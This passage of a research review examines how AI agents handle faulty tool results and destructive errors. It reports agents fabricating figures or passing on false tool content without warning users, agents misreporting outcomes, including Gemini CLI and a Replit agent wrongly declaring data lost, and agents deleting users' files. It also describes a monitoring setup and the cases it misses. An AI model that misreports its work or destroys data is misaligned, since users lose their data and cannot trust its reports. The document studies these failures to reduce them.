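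The three explicit faults had almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. That fits the difference in difficulty, since a timeout message is easy to recognise, but an agent can only recognise an impossible fuel reading by comparing it with the size of the tank.

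Tests that look only at the end state would miss most of this damage. After the agent received a wrong value, the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs of the same task. Kraishan altered the value shown to the agent but not the underlying records, so the harm was mainly in what the agent then told the user.

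### How often false content reaches the user

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (first circulated as *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*), Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models included false content from a tool in their final answers. They replaced the relevant part of each tool result with something false but plausible. The models adopted the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries written by another model, and 35.5% for calculations run as code.

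The search rate is much higher than the 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data in the Carnegie Mellon test, but differences between the tests would produce a gap. RetryRealistic always left the agent a reliable way to get the answer. In the search test, Yang and colleagues inserted the same false answer into every search, so an agent that kept searching found more support for it. They also counted only cases in which the false content reached the agent.

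Agents are often right to trust a search result over a model's memory, because a model's knowledge goes out of date. The team therefore also tested questions that a model could answer correctly without any tool. Models still replaced the right answer with the false result in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code. For instance, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several switched to a monkey named Albert II after receiving altered search results.

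With code, whether models adopted a wrong output seemed to depend more on its source than on the output itself. Six of the models adopted the wrong output at an average rate of 40.2% when it came from the code tool and 1.8% when the user supplied it as text. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the agent's access to tools, so trust in the tool may not explain the whole gap. There was no such difference with search.

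Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports more encouraging results from 3,175 runs in which researchers altered one important tool output and left all later outputs unaltered. In 87.5% of the runs that a judge assessed, the agent still reached the correct answer, usually without mentioning the error. The researchers used questions that the agent had already answered correctly, which makes recovery more likely. Still, the result suggests that agents often recover from one wrong value if they go on to consult reliable sources.

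How harshly to judge the agent also depends on whether it had reason to doubt the value. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated shops and airlines. In one case, the tool confirms a change to a flight reservation without making it. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, but it may first tell the customer that the flight is changed. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false value and evidence against that value appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, the agent acted before looking for contradictory evidence, as the agent with the revenue records did.

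### Whether reasoning helps

The two main experiments appear to give conflicting results about reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without letting the models write out their reasoning before calling tools. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial results. It rose for every model. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. A model that writes before it acts has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete.

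Kraishan, by contrast, found that reasoning models were less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem. Each of these models, which work through a problem in a separate phase before responding, was compared with a model from the same family that lacks this phase or had it switched off. The gap was 9.3 points on average and 16.6 points in the Qwen family. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about as often as the others.

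The Carnegie Mellon experiment, however, compares some reasoning with none, because its agents without reasoning couldn't comment on a result before acting. Kraishan's compares more reasoning with less, since the ordinary models could still write a message between tool calls and the reasoning models had a thinking phase as well. The 9.3-point gap also covers all four of Kraishan's faults, three of which came with an error message, so it doesn't measure how well reasoning models spot wrong values.

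The experiments also measure different things. The Carnegie Mellon figure depends on whether the final answer was true. Kraishan's depends on what the agent wrote after seeing the faulty result, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed. A reasoning model that spots the fault while thinking and switches to another tool without mentioning it will score low on noticing and high on changing its actions, which is the pattern Kraishan found. Kraishan favours another explanation, that the thinking phase helps models come up with alternatives more than it helps them check values.

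Evidence from Yang and colleagues supports the measurement explanation, at least for Qwen, because thinking helped the Qwen3 models resist false data. The thinking version of the larger model adopted false search results in 57.7% of cases, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. For code, the rates were 19.2% and 37.9%. The smaller model showed the same pattern.

When the two thinking models passed on a wrong calculation, their reasoning often identified the problem. It mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, though those figures include remarks about minor matters such as rounding. The correct value itself appeared in 73% and 64%. The smaller model never warned the user in these runs, and the larger one did so in 7% of them.

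The most likely interpretation is that reasoning helps agents resist bad data, and that an agent's messages don't reliably show what it has noticed. Kraishan used only three pairs of models, so the evidence is limited. Labeling the hidden reasoning from the same trials would test this interpretation directly.

### Which models these results cover

Several models in the two main experiments are small or old. The Carnegie Mellon team used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Neither experiment tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as the one OpenAI introduced in *GPT-6 Astra*.

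The problem appears to be smaller in somewhat stronger models, but it persists. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of their search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with an average of 68.0% for the original 14 models on the full set.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recovery was about 37 points lower when a fault produced a well-formed wrong result than when it produced an explicit error. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 4.9 points in recovering from faults.

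Newer models may still have improved a great deal, as they did at asking for missing information, so these exact rates shouldn't be applied to them. But if a truncated result contains no sign that rows are missing, even a very capable agent has to suspect a gap and check for it.

### Checking the answer against the tools

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, oversees the agent with the help of ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each later step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times.

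When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks whether the tool outputs support it. Code extracts the main figures from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer contains no figures, the monitor prompts the agent to restate its result. In the remaining cases, a model checks only whether the agent has answered the user's question.

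An answer that fails a check goes back to the agent, which can revise and resubmit it once. An early version of the monitor only prompted a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model had no way to determine the right answer, so its judgments were close to guesses.

The finished monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The weakest agents gained most, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 19% to 39% correct and Llama 3.1 70B from 33% to 55%. Some of that gain probably came from a stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final check. For Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, most of them to review steps.

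It helped least with truncated data, the fault that caused the most fabrication, where the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts reviewing steps after an error appears, and a truncated result produces no error, so in 224 of the 324 runs it never intervened. The final check doesn't catch the mistake either, because it compares the answer with the tool's output, which is itself wrong. In the revenue task, code that adds up the rows the agent received gets $32,000, which matches the agent's answer.

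### Telling the agent to be careful

Prompting an agent takes far fewer resources than monitoring it. When the Carnegie Mellon team added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. The largest drop was on denied permissions, from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help with partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats the data as complete doesn't detect that it is making anything up.

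Kraishan tried an instruction that seems better suited to the problem, which told the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. This didn't help either. Agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without thinking, so it is weak evidence about other models.

Zhu and colleagues got better results with a longer, more detailed prompt that warned of possible tool failures and described ways to recover. In tasks where a tool returned a wrong result once and then worked normally, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. The gain may depend on whether the model is strong enough to follow the advice and on how obvious the errors are. One of the team's examples of a wrong result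 is a negative stock count, which is easier to question than a plausible total.

Telling an agent to be more suspicious of tool results can also make it doubt correct data. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with their existing knowledge, adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy unchanged.

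In the revenue task, the agent lacked only the expected number of rows, and none of these instructions provides it. That number has to come from outside the truncated result, such as from a separate count or a total that the data's owner publishes with the records. Code could then compare it with the number of rows received and, if they differ, stop the run before the agent adds anything up.

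## Files lost after a failed command was read as a success

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He asked it to move the files from one folder into a new folder. The files disappeared from the old folder, he could not find the new one, and Gemini reported that it had permanently lost his data. News reports and incident databases attributed the loss to a failed command that Gemini had treated as successful.

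Gupta later found the files, so the usual account of the cause is probably wrong. The case is still instructive because Gemini treated the files as moved, and later declared them lost, without establishing where they were either time. Researchers who inject tool faults know which call went wrong, but here the cause has to be inferred from the session.

### The incident as first reported

Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the folder's files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The fullest news account is WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). A discussion on the forum Hacker News, copied on the site frontpage, adds details of the commands.

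1. Gemini could not rename the folder it was running in, so it proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up, which should have been Gupta's desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file. When Gemini looked at the old folder again, only subfolders remained, and it tried to move those one by one.
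4. Gupta found no new folder on his desktop and asked Gemini to undo the moves. It searched without success and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."

Gupta concluded that `mkdir` had failed, so the folder never existed and each move overwrote the previous file. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the same explanation and reports that all but one file were overwritten. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes a Mashable report, adds that the remaining file was the last one moved.

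### Three files and a folder that doesn't exist

The overwriting Gupta described can happen. Suppose an agent moves notes.txt, budget.txt and photo.jpg one at a time to `..\project`, assuming "project" is a folder. If nothing by that name exists, Windows treats "project" as the new name for the file being moved.

| Command | What "project" is afterwards | Contents lost |
|---|---|---|
| `move notes.txt ..\project` | A file containing the notes | None |
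| `move budget.txt ..\project` | A file containing the budget | Notes |
| `move photo.jpg ..\project` | A file containing the photo | Notes and budget |

Each of the three commands succeeds in moving one file. The result is a single file called "project", which contains the photo but no longer has the extension that identifies it as an image.

Windows normally prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file. According to a Hacker News commenter, it skips the prompt when the command runs from a batch file (a stored list of commands), and an agent may well run its commands that way. Ending the destination with a backslash, as in `move notes.txt ..\project\`, prevents the problem because Windows then accepts only an existing folder and otherwise stops with an error.

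A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a script to rename a set of files, and the script overwrote them. The user blamed the script entirely, since the request had been straightforward, and found no local backup.

### What the session shows and what Gemini wrote about it

Gupta's files were probably not overwritten in this way. Gemini moved them with a single command containing an asterisk, and two Hacker News commenters pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a name that isn't a folder, stopping with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third commenter thought that Windows creates the missing folder in that case, but neither behavior would overwrite anything. Overwriting would also have left a file named "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop. Commenters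 who read the session found no trace of that file, nor any error from `mkdir`.

The last comment in the thread quotes a retraction that Gupta posted under his bug report: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." The root is the top level of the drive, several folders above a normal desktop. The quotation is second-hand, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted. Still, the retraction fits the commands better than the first explanation does. One commenter had already guessed that `mkdir` worked but Gemini's commands were running from an unexpected folder, so the two dots didn't point to the desktop. If so, every command may have succeeded, but in the wrong folder.

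Gemini's explanation was therefore probably wrong too. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had "sent your files to an unknown location". The second statement was accurate, but Gemini's conclusion that the data was lost was wrong.

A model's explanation of its own mistake, like this one, is weak evidence of what went wrong. The model generates a plausible account by rereading the session, usually for a user who has just complained, and has no other record of what happened on the disk. The account can still be a useful lead, since the model reads a long session faster than a person can, but someone has to check it against the files.

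In this case people repeated it instead. Gupta wrote his analysis with AI's help and said he knew almost nothing about how Windows commands work. In his retraction he blamed the analyses by Gemini and Claude for sending him "down a bad rabbit hole". By then the press had picked up the story. The AI Incident Database still describes the deletion as permanent, and OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists irreversible data loss.

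The same thing happened in the same month to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. An agent from the company Replit deleted his production database and told him that no rollback was possible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. Vanlightly, a software engineer who wrote about both cases, concluded that agents fail at recovery as well as at the original task, and that developers should plan for recovery from the start. That is right, and both cases also suggest that users should keep looking for their data after an agent says it is gone.

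### Reading the disk after an action

WinBuzzer identifies the missing step as a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk after a command meant to change it. Before moving anything, Gemini could have listed the parent folder to check whether "anuraag_xyz project" existed. After the move, it could have compared the files in the new folder with those moved out of the old one.

Such a check has to test the assumption that might be false. If the two dots pointed to the wrong place, listing `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have shown all the files in a folder, because the listing would have followed the same wrong path as the move. Gemini would then have told Gupta that everything was on his desktop. A better check prints the folder's full path, starting with the drive letter, so that the agent or the user can see that the files aren't on the desktop.

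Gemini may also have been unable to check where the files went. During the session it repeatedly stated that it could see only the files inside its project folder, yet its commands evidently moved files out of that folder. An agent that can write to places it can't read will sooner or later have to assume that a write worked. The developer can fix this by giving the agent the same boundaries for reading and writing. In Gupta's case, wider read access would have let Gemini find the files, while limiting writes to the project folder would have stopped the move.

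The check is most useful early. In the three-file example, an agent that checks after the first command finds a file where it expected a folder. The notes are still intact, and the agent can recover them by renaming "project" back to notes.txt. After the second command, the notes are gone, and no later command in the sequence can bring them back. Agents can also avoid the risk by copying the files, comparing the copies with the originals, and only then deleting the originals.

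An agent that tries to repair damage can add to it or hide it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library rejected. A check for that rejection alone would have passed, although none of the six files had its original contents.

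### The home directories that GPT-5.6 deleted

A year after Gupta's session, users of Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said on 16 July that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that most involved a mistake with $HOME.

$HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up when they run. It holds the location of the user's home directory, the folder that contains their documents, settings and other files. According to Sottiaux, the model tries to point $HOME to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deletes the real home directory. Redirecting $HOME can be sensible because it keeps a test from altering the user's own settings. The mistake could plausibly happen if the new value applies to one command but not the next. The agent would then run a command meant to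 delete the temporary directory, but $HOME would still refer to the real one.

If that is what happened, the error resembles Gupta's. A name in a command pointed to a different location than the agent had assumed, and the agent acted without checking. Printing $HOME just before the deletion would have exposed the mistake.

Sottiaux also said this most commonly occurred when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without the sandbox that normally confines its commands and without automatic review of its actions. Those settings determined how much the mistake could destroy, though they did not cause it. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents make more decisions without approval partly because it saves time.

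More capable models have not removed the problem, since GPT-5.6 was far stronger than the models of mid-2025. They may have made it much rarer, but OpenAI gave no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so a handful of reports can't be turned into a rate. Even if only one run in a million deleted a home directory, a service with ten million runs a day would produce ten such deletions daily. As models improve, people also hand over longer tasks and watch them less closely.

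In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum about a deletion outside the project folder, one user listed the protections a coding agent should have by default: a strict boundary around the project, confirmation before deleting a folder and its contents, a preview of large deletions, and moving deleted files to the Recycle Bin. The boundary and the Recycle Bin look the most dependable, because confirmations and previews help only if the user reads them.

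### Returning to an earlier state

AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, lets an agent undo part of a run. Before each of the model's decisions, it saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its workspace. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed. AgentRewind then restores the files and context to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

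To test AgentRewind, the team built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that isn't met. The agent can keep trying until it meets them all or fails the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on from where they were completed 62.2% of the tasks, while agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The gain was 23 points in a second harness and 16 in a third. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was only about four points, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

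In another test, the agent resumed 50 failed runs from exactly the same point. It recovered 8% of them by carrying on and 30% with AgentRewind. Even with checkpoints, this model did not recover most of the runs.

Removing one part of the system at a time shows why the two halves of a checkpoint have to match.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
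| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, no note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's context went back to before the mistake, but the disk still contained the mistake's effects, so the context no longer matched the files. Restoring both the context and the disk without a note also did worse than carrying on, presumably because the agent had forgotten the mistake and repeated it.

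In the Astropy task, an agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It went back to the checkpoint just before that command, which restored the six original files and kept the finished repairs to the library. It then met all ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure also got its original files back, but it lost the repairs every time and never finished the task in 26 restarts.

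Agents in MettleBench get a reliable message when their work is wrong, which Gupta's session lacked. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on such outside checks to recognise when a run has stalled. Without one, an agent that has read a failed move as a success has no reason to rewind. AgentRewind also covers only the workspace. It could have restored Gupta's files to their old folder, but not a home directory outside the workspace.

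### Effects on other people's systems

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall a message that an agent has sent to another organisation. Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent submitted a false report through a public website, rewinding would restore the agent's files, but the recipient would still have the report until someone noticed the mistake and corrected it.

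Even when an outside system works properly, an agent may not know whether its action took effect. For example, the confirmation of a refund might get lost. A payment service can use keys to recognize and ignore repeated requests. This makes a request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the limits of that safeguard. Xu took 96 tool requests that two language models had generated in advance, for actions such as updating a support ticket, and ran them through a purpose-built harness. The harness injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and duplicate requests, while a separate log at the receiving end recorded what happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

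The full version of the harness wrote each action in a ledger before sending it, attached a key so that the target could ignore repeats, and after a crash checked with the target whether the action had taken effect. Xu calls this last step reconciliation. In 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request, the full version never repeated an action, while each of the three simpler versions did so in 117.

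Xu then removed protections from the full version. Without the ledger, the target still ignored repeats, and no action happened twice. But in all 170 relevant trials, the harness had no record that an action that had taken effect was finished. It recovered correctly in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 in the full version. With the ledger but without reconciliation, again no action happened twice. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened.

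That last result follows partly from the design, since this harness reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it. Another harness might safely repeat the request and get the answer from the reply, if the target handles the key correctly. The targets here were also simulated and under Xu's control. The distinction still holds for ordinary file commands. Running `mkdir` a second time is harmless, but Gemini wouldn't have learned from it where Gupta's files were.

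With all its protections, the harness handled about a seventh as many actions per unit of time as the simplest version, which kept no durable records and let unauthorised actions through. It also didn't mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. These drawbacks are too great for reading a file or searching a catalogue, but for a refund or a deletion, a slow answer or an admission of uncertainty usually does less harm than a wrong guess.

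## Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

A long run gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake stays in its prompt. The agent may then reuse the wrong item as if it were true, as the hotel agent did with booking B-187. Mistakes in the prompt may also make new, unrelated mistakes more likely, an effect known as self-conditioning. Research on this effect concerns what the model itself wrote, though wrong values can also enter the prompt through tools and summaries of the history.

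### A constant error rate

The simplest way to analyze a long task is to assume that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, *p*. The chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is then *pᵗ*. Solving *pᵗ* = *s* for *t* gives the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s*, which is *t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
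|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The formula rests on two assumptions. Accuracy has to stay the same throughout the task, with each step independent of the others, and the model must never correct itself, so that a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state both and use the formula only to build intuition. They borrow the assumptions from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose slides for a 2023 debate included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before.)

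The same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion, that a gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a test of single questions can make a large difference to long tasks. This is the illusion in the paper's title. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds about eight steps to the length of task a model completes half the time, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles that length from 346 steps to 693.

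The second assumption often fails for real agents. For example, the agent that typed an airport code into the browser's address bar noticed its mistake one step later and carried on. It is harder to tell from ordinary runs whether accuracy stays constant, because the later steps of a real task may be more difficult than the early ones.

### A running sum

A model can fail a long task because its plan is bad, because it lacks some knowledge, or because it slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, so they supplied the knowledge and the plan. Each run starts by giving the model a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The sequence of words is the plan, and the steps don't get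 harder as the run goes on.

In the paper's sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the model should give running totals of 88, 57 and −7. Suppose it answers 58 after "coach" and −6 after "doubt". The −6 is wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from 58, so the researchers count only the 58 as a mistake. Their measure of accuracy on a turn ignores errors carried over from earlier turns, so any fall in accuracy comes from new mistakes.

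The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and required them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would do about as badly, but in these tests accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

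Keeping a running total was the difficult part of the step. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Correct and corrupted histories

Long prompts can make a model less accurate whatever they contain. In an ordinary run, the model's own mistakes also accumulate as the prompt grows, so either could explain a drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two possible causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers. They set the share of wrong answers while keeping the format and number of turns the same.

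When the history is completely correct, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the prompt. If accuracy at turn 100 is lower when the history contains more errors, length can't explain the difference, because the same number of turns come before turn 100 in every version.

| Models | Accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history | Effect of adding errors to the history |
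|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, answering directly | Lower than at the start, but better in larger models | Falls further as errors increase |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, answering directly | Nearly perfect | Falls as errors increase |
| Qwen3, reasoning before each answer | Stable | None, even when every earlier answer is wrong |

Increasing model size nearly eliminated the trouble with length at 100 turns, but the very large models in the middle row were still less accurate when their history was full of errors.

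Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes after seeing their own because training teaches them to predict the likely continuation of a text. This helps when the prompt contains good examples, because the model follows their pattern. But when a transcript is full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at following patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. Varying the error rate also can't show whether wrong sums attributed to another speaker would do the same damage.

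### After the first mistake

A small rise in the error rate considerably shortens the stretch a model completes without mistakes. In an invented example, step *i* fails with probability 1% plus 0.05 × *i* percentage points, so the rate rises from 1.05% at step 1 to 2.8% at step 36. The chance of having made no mistakes falls below one half at step 36, compared with step 69 if the rate stays at 1%. With the rising rate, that chance is about 15% by step 69.

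Self-conditioning alone can't produce that curve, though, because it starts only after a model's first mistake. In another invented case, a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps after it. Over 100 steps, the chance of a perfect run is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5.

Further mistakes hardly matter in a sum, since one uncorrected mistake already makes the final total wrong, but they can matter a great deal when an agent is able to repair its work. An agent that makes one mistake while editing a program may well find and fix it, but it is less likely to find all of them if it has made three. Self-conditioning therefore does harm mainly by making recovery less likely, and the formula *pᵗ* can't measure that harm because it leaves out recovery.

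### Models that reason before answering

In the same paper, Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned when their thinking phase was switched on. They propose two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. The software also removes the thinking text of earlier turns from the prompt, so the model approaches each turn more independently. The researchers read the thinking text and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

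Ordinary models (Gemma3) that were asked to think step by step still became less accurate when their history contained errors. This test was harder to run cleanly because the researchers had to invent faulty reasoning to go with each faulty answer.

A model can safely ignore its earlier answers in this task because the prompt still contains every word and number. An agent often has to rely on its earlier outputs. If the hotel agent wrote "identity verified" ten steps ago, that note may be its only evidence unless it repeats the check. If the note is wrong, a reasoning model that relies on it can do every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person.

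Thinking also let models do far more in one reply. The researchers searched for the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These four models date from 2025, so their counts are now out of date. The counts also measure how much a model can do within one reply, and a model that does well on that could still be sensitive to mistakes in earlier turns.

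### Mistakes in agent tasks

A running sum is much simpler than the tasks people give agents, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and counted those in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead the agent to repeat them. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulated home) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results until it could no longer succeed.

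The researchers caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks, which is why they value the controlled experiment. An agent can repeat itself because its history misleads it or because it cannot find a better action, and an annotated failure looks much the same either way. The percentages are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often self-conditioning might be involved.

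Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, come closest to repeating the controlled experiment with a real agent task. They first observed ordinary runs of Qwen3 8B on ALFWorld. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. This comparison can't establish that the errors caused the failed runs, because hard tasks produce more of both, and a stuck agent keeps adding errors until it runs out of time.

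The team therefore stopped unfinished runs a quarter or half of the way through and resumed each from that point with different versions of its history. One version had up to three failed actions added, each with its error message. Another had neutral turns of the same length added. The simulated home and the number of actions remaining were the same in every version. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with resuming from an unaltered history.

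| Turns added | Point in the run | Failed actions added | Neutral turns added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text in all six comparisons, which supports the finding from the running sum. But the effect is modest. With three added turns, neutral text caused about two thirds as much loss as failed actions did, so most of the loss came from length or interruption. In the running sum, more errors consistently meant lower accuracy, but here the extra harm doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures. Three turns may be too few to show a trend.

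Wang and colleagues also deleted failed actions from histories. Removing one raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. The larger gain is hard to interpret because that test could include only runs with at least two failures, and deleting turns also shortens the prompt.

The errors in the ALFWorld experiment were all visible to the agent, unlike the wrong totals in the running-sum experiment, which nothing marked as wrong. The ALFWorld result shows that even a failure the agent knows about can make the rest of the run a little worse, but it doesn't measure the effect of an unflagged mistake.

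The distinction also matters for the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, which is to train models with one reward for completing the task and another for the share of tool calls that run without an error. On ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B completed 41.2% of tasks after this training, compared with 31.2% after training on task success alone, and the average share of its history taken up by failed actions fell from 8.7% to 2.8%. The gain in completed tasks matters most here, and it is substantial, but a call that runs without an error can still be wrong. The hotel agent's search for bookings by "town" would have earned the full reward for valid calls, because the lenient tool accepted it. Developers who reward valid calls should make sure that their tools reject bad requests, or the training may favour mistakes that produce no error over mistakes that do.

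### When a model corrects itself

Growing error rates and reused wrong values matter largely because agents can't reliably find their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents, report that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model has something external to check against. A model that rereads its answer with no new information has only the same text and abilities that produced the mistake.

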